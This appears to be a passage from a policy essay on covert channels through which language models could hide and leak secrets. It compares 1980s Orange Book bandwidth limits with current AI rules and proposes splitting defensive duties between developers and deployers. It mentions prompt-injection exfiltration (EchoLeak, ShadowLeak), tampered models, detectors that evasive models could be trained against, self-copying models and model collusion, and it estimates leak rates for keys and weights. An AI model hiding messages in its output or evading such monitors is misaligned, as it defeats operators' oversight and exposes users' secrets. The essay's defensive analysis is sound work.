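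As a compromise, security researchers usually tell the vendor first and the public after a fix. This worked for EchoLeak, because Microsoft could repair its own servers before anyone published the details. If a vendor declines to act, as Google did over invisible text in Gemini, publication may be the only way for customers to learn that they need their own filter.

Private warnings work less well for downloaded models. A publisher who tampered with a model on purpose will not fix it, and a hub that removes the file cannot delete the copies people already have. A researcher who finds a tampered model could warn the hub first and then publish the file's fingerprint, so users can check their copies without learning how to read the leaked secrets.

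Publishing a defence can also help an attacker. Westphal and colleagues described the repetitive prompts that exposed their evasive models, and an attacker could train against similar prompts. A hub could use the published method but write its own prompts and keep them private. The method's error rates should still be public, because a buyer cannot judge a detector without knowing how often it misses messages and how often it flags clean text.

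### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department dealt with covert channels in the 1980s, when its computers held files at different levels of secrecy. A malicious program with access to secret files could signal to an unclassified program by, for example, repeatedly filling and emptying a shared disk. The National Computer Security Center created criteria for evaluating how well computer systems resisted such threats. The criteria, known as the "Orange Book" because of their cover, first appeared in August 1983, and the better-known edition followed in December 1985.

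The criteria sorted systems into divisions from D, the lowest, to A. To reach class B2 or higher, a vendor had to search its system thoroughly for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. Class B2 covered channels that work by changing something stored on the machine, and class B3 added those that work through timing.

The Orange Book also gave guidance on how fast was too fast:

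- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counted as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel was acceptable in most settings, since closing it could slow the whole system.
- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to record the channel's use wherever possible.

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* later told vendors what to analyse and evaluators how to check the work, and some of its advice went beyond what the Orange Book required. Vendors also passed part of the work to application developers. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* tells developers of privileged applications to find and eliminate covert channels, and gives the example of a queue that one program can fill or empty to signal to another.

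These limits fit language models poorly. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second in one conversation, with four characters to a token. At the 3 bits per kilobyte that survived paraphrasing in the 2023 experiment, the conversation could leak 0.6 bits per second, which would have been acceptable in 1985. But a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day could leak about 35,000 bits per second at the same rate. The size of the secret matters as much as the speed of the leak. At 1 bit per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years, but stealing a 128-bit key would take about two minutes.

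Fixed limits also become outdated. *Covert Channels* cites a 1996 memorandum for the US Naval Research Laboratory which concluded that faster multiprocessor systems made fast covert channels much more likely. A limit for language models would have to depend on how much text one recipient can collect and how small the secret is. It would be more useful to measure bits per response than bits per second, and to limit the total number of bits that can reach one customer before a key changes.

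The Orange Book's procedure is easier to reuse. A vendor had to look for covert channels, determine the maximum bandwidth of each and let an evaluator examine the analysis. A server operator can already do something similar, because a replay check gives an upper limit on the number of hidden bits, whatever code the thief uses. An application provider cannot be as thorough, because nobody can list every feature of a text that might carry a message. It would have to report which codes it tested and which decoder it used, since a weak decoder makes a channel's capacity look smaller than it is.

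The separate threshold for recording is also worth copying, because it would let an operator leave a small channel open when closing it would harm the product, and still record evidence of its use.

### Current rules and guidance

None of the main AI rules for companies works like the Orange Book. The closest is probably the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models, which applies only to the most capable models. Companies can comply with the underlying law in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

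The chapter's security measures do not mention covert channels, although several would help against them. Signatories must protect weights from theft, for example by limiting the rate of output, and guard against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. They must also run bug bounties where appropriate and give outsiders a secure way to report flaws. These measures protect only weights that a signatory has not released, so they do not help a hospital with a downloaded model.

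The attackers in the chapter are weaker than those in the replay studies. The chapter defines a non-state external threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, whereas Rinberg and colleagues designed their check partly to help against leading cyber powers.

The rules on testing may be more useful. Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, which can include its activations, raw token scores and reasoning traces, as well as a version with the fewest safety measures. That is most of what they would need to run probes or measure the steganographic gap. In many cases the developer must also bring in independent evaluators. The code lists collusion between models as a possible source of risk, and ALLAI (2025) notes that the code's suggested safety measures include transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning. But a developer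 could give evaluators all this access without anyone testing for hidden messages.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the Orange Book's approach in its general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Control SC-31 calls for an organisation to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems leave it out, so an agency has to choose to add it. NIST wrote the control for computer systems in general, and it gives no method for estimating the bandwidth of a channel hidden in a language model's wording.

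OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, concentrates on leaks like those in Copilot. The 2025 edition of its top ten risks for language model applications puts prompt injection first, and one of its examples is an image link that sends out a private conversation. None of the ten headings is about covert channels. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has entries for stealing data through a model's interface and for hiding private information in a response that the user's software then displays. Neither entry covers messages hidden in the choice of words. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The code is voluntary and meant to feed into an international standard.

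The newest commitments come from an accord between the White House and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. The companies are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

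None of these commitments mentions covert channels, but the companies could still cover them in the standards they write in January. A modest start would be to test reasoning traces before each major release, replay a sample of responses on separate machines, and show the auditor the error rates of both checks.

### Who should carry the main duty

The case for giving developers the main duty is that they have the most access and are few in number. Only they can test a closed model's full reasoning traces, and one fix in training can protect every customer. They also have a reason to protect their own weights. However, many leaks depend on how the model is deployed. EchoLeak, for example, relied on flaws in Copilot that a different application using the same model might not have had.

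Deployers (companies that build models into products or use them at work) know which data is confidential and where the output goes. They can also apply the easiest dependable fixes, such as refusing to load outside images. But a small company can't inspect a closed model, and a customer may not see the leak, as in the ShadowLeak attack.

The evidence better supports sharing the duty between developers and deployers, provided the rules specify who does what. Otherwise, a deployer may assume the developer tested for hidden messages while the developer assumes the deployer filters them. The EU marking code has a workable arrangement for watermarks, in which a company that builds on another's model may rely on the supplier's test results but remains responsible for its own product.

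For covert channels, developers would be responsible for testing traces and reporting the results, including which codes and paraphrasers they used. Whoever runs the servers would arrange replay by a team or company that does not control those servers. Application providers would be responsible for characters, links and images, and the operator of a shared platform would keep records connecting each agent's behaviour across sessions. An organisation that uses a model would decide which secrets the model may access.

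Responsibility for defences is hardest to assign for downloaded models, because the publisher may be anonymous or malicious. A rule could require large hubs, rather than publishers, to test popular models and display the results. Smaller hubs might not be able to afford testing, and some publishers would move to them. An organisation with valuable secrets would still need its own rule, such as refusing any model with no test result or known publisher.
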